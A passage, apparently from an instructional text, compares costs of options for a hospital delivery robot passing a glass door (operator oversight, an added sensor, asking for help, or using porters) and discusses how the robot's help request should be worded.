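|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator without the explanation | 6 | 9 | 27 | 129 | 1,209 |
| Operator with the explanation | 2 | 27 | 33 | 67 | 427 |
| Added sensor | 1 | 2 | 5 | 22 | 202 |
| Robot requests help at the door | 1 | 30 | 33 | 50 | 230 |
| Porters make the deliveries | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

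The totals leave out the price of the sensor and the wages of the operator who watches every run. With these numbers, the explanation is never the cheapest option. The sensor is best when a crash has a low or moderate cost, unless the sensor's price cancels the saving. When a crash costs 200, the robot should avoid the corridor.

The robot can ask for help only because its scanner detects the door frame, so it can ask every time it reaches one. The car in the ambulance example has no similar cue for when to ask. The person who answers also needs to know what to look for. If the robot asks only "May I proceed?", she may glance at an apparently empty corridor and say yes. If it asks "Is the glass door open?", she would know what to check. The evaluator can test the two messages in the same way as the instructions.

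An explanation is cheap and available immediately, so the hospital might use it while waiting for the sensor. If the test shows that operators miss too many closed doors even with the explanation, the porters should make the deliveries until the sensor arrives.
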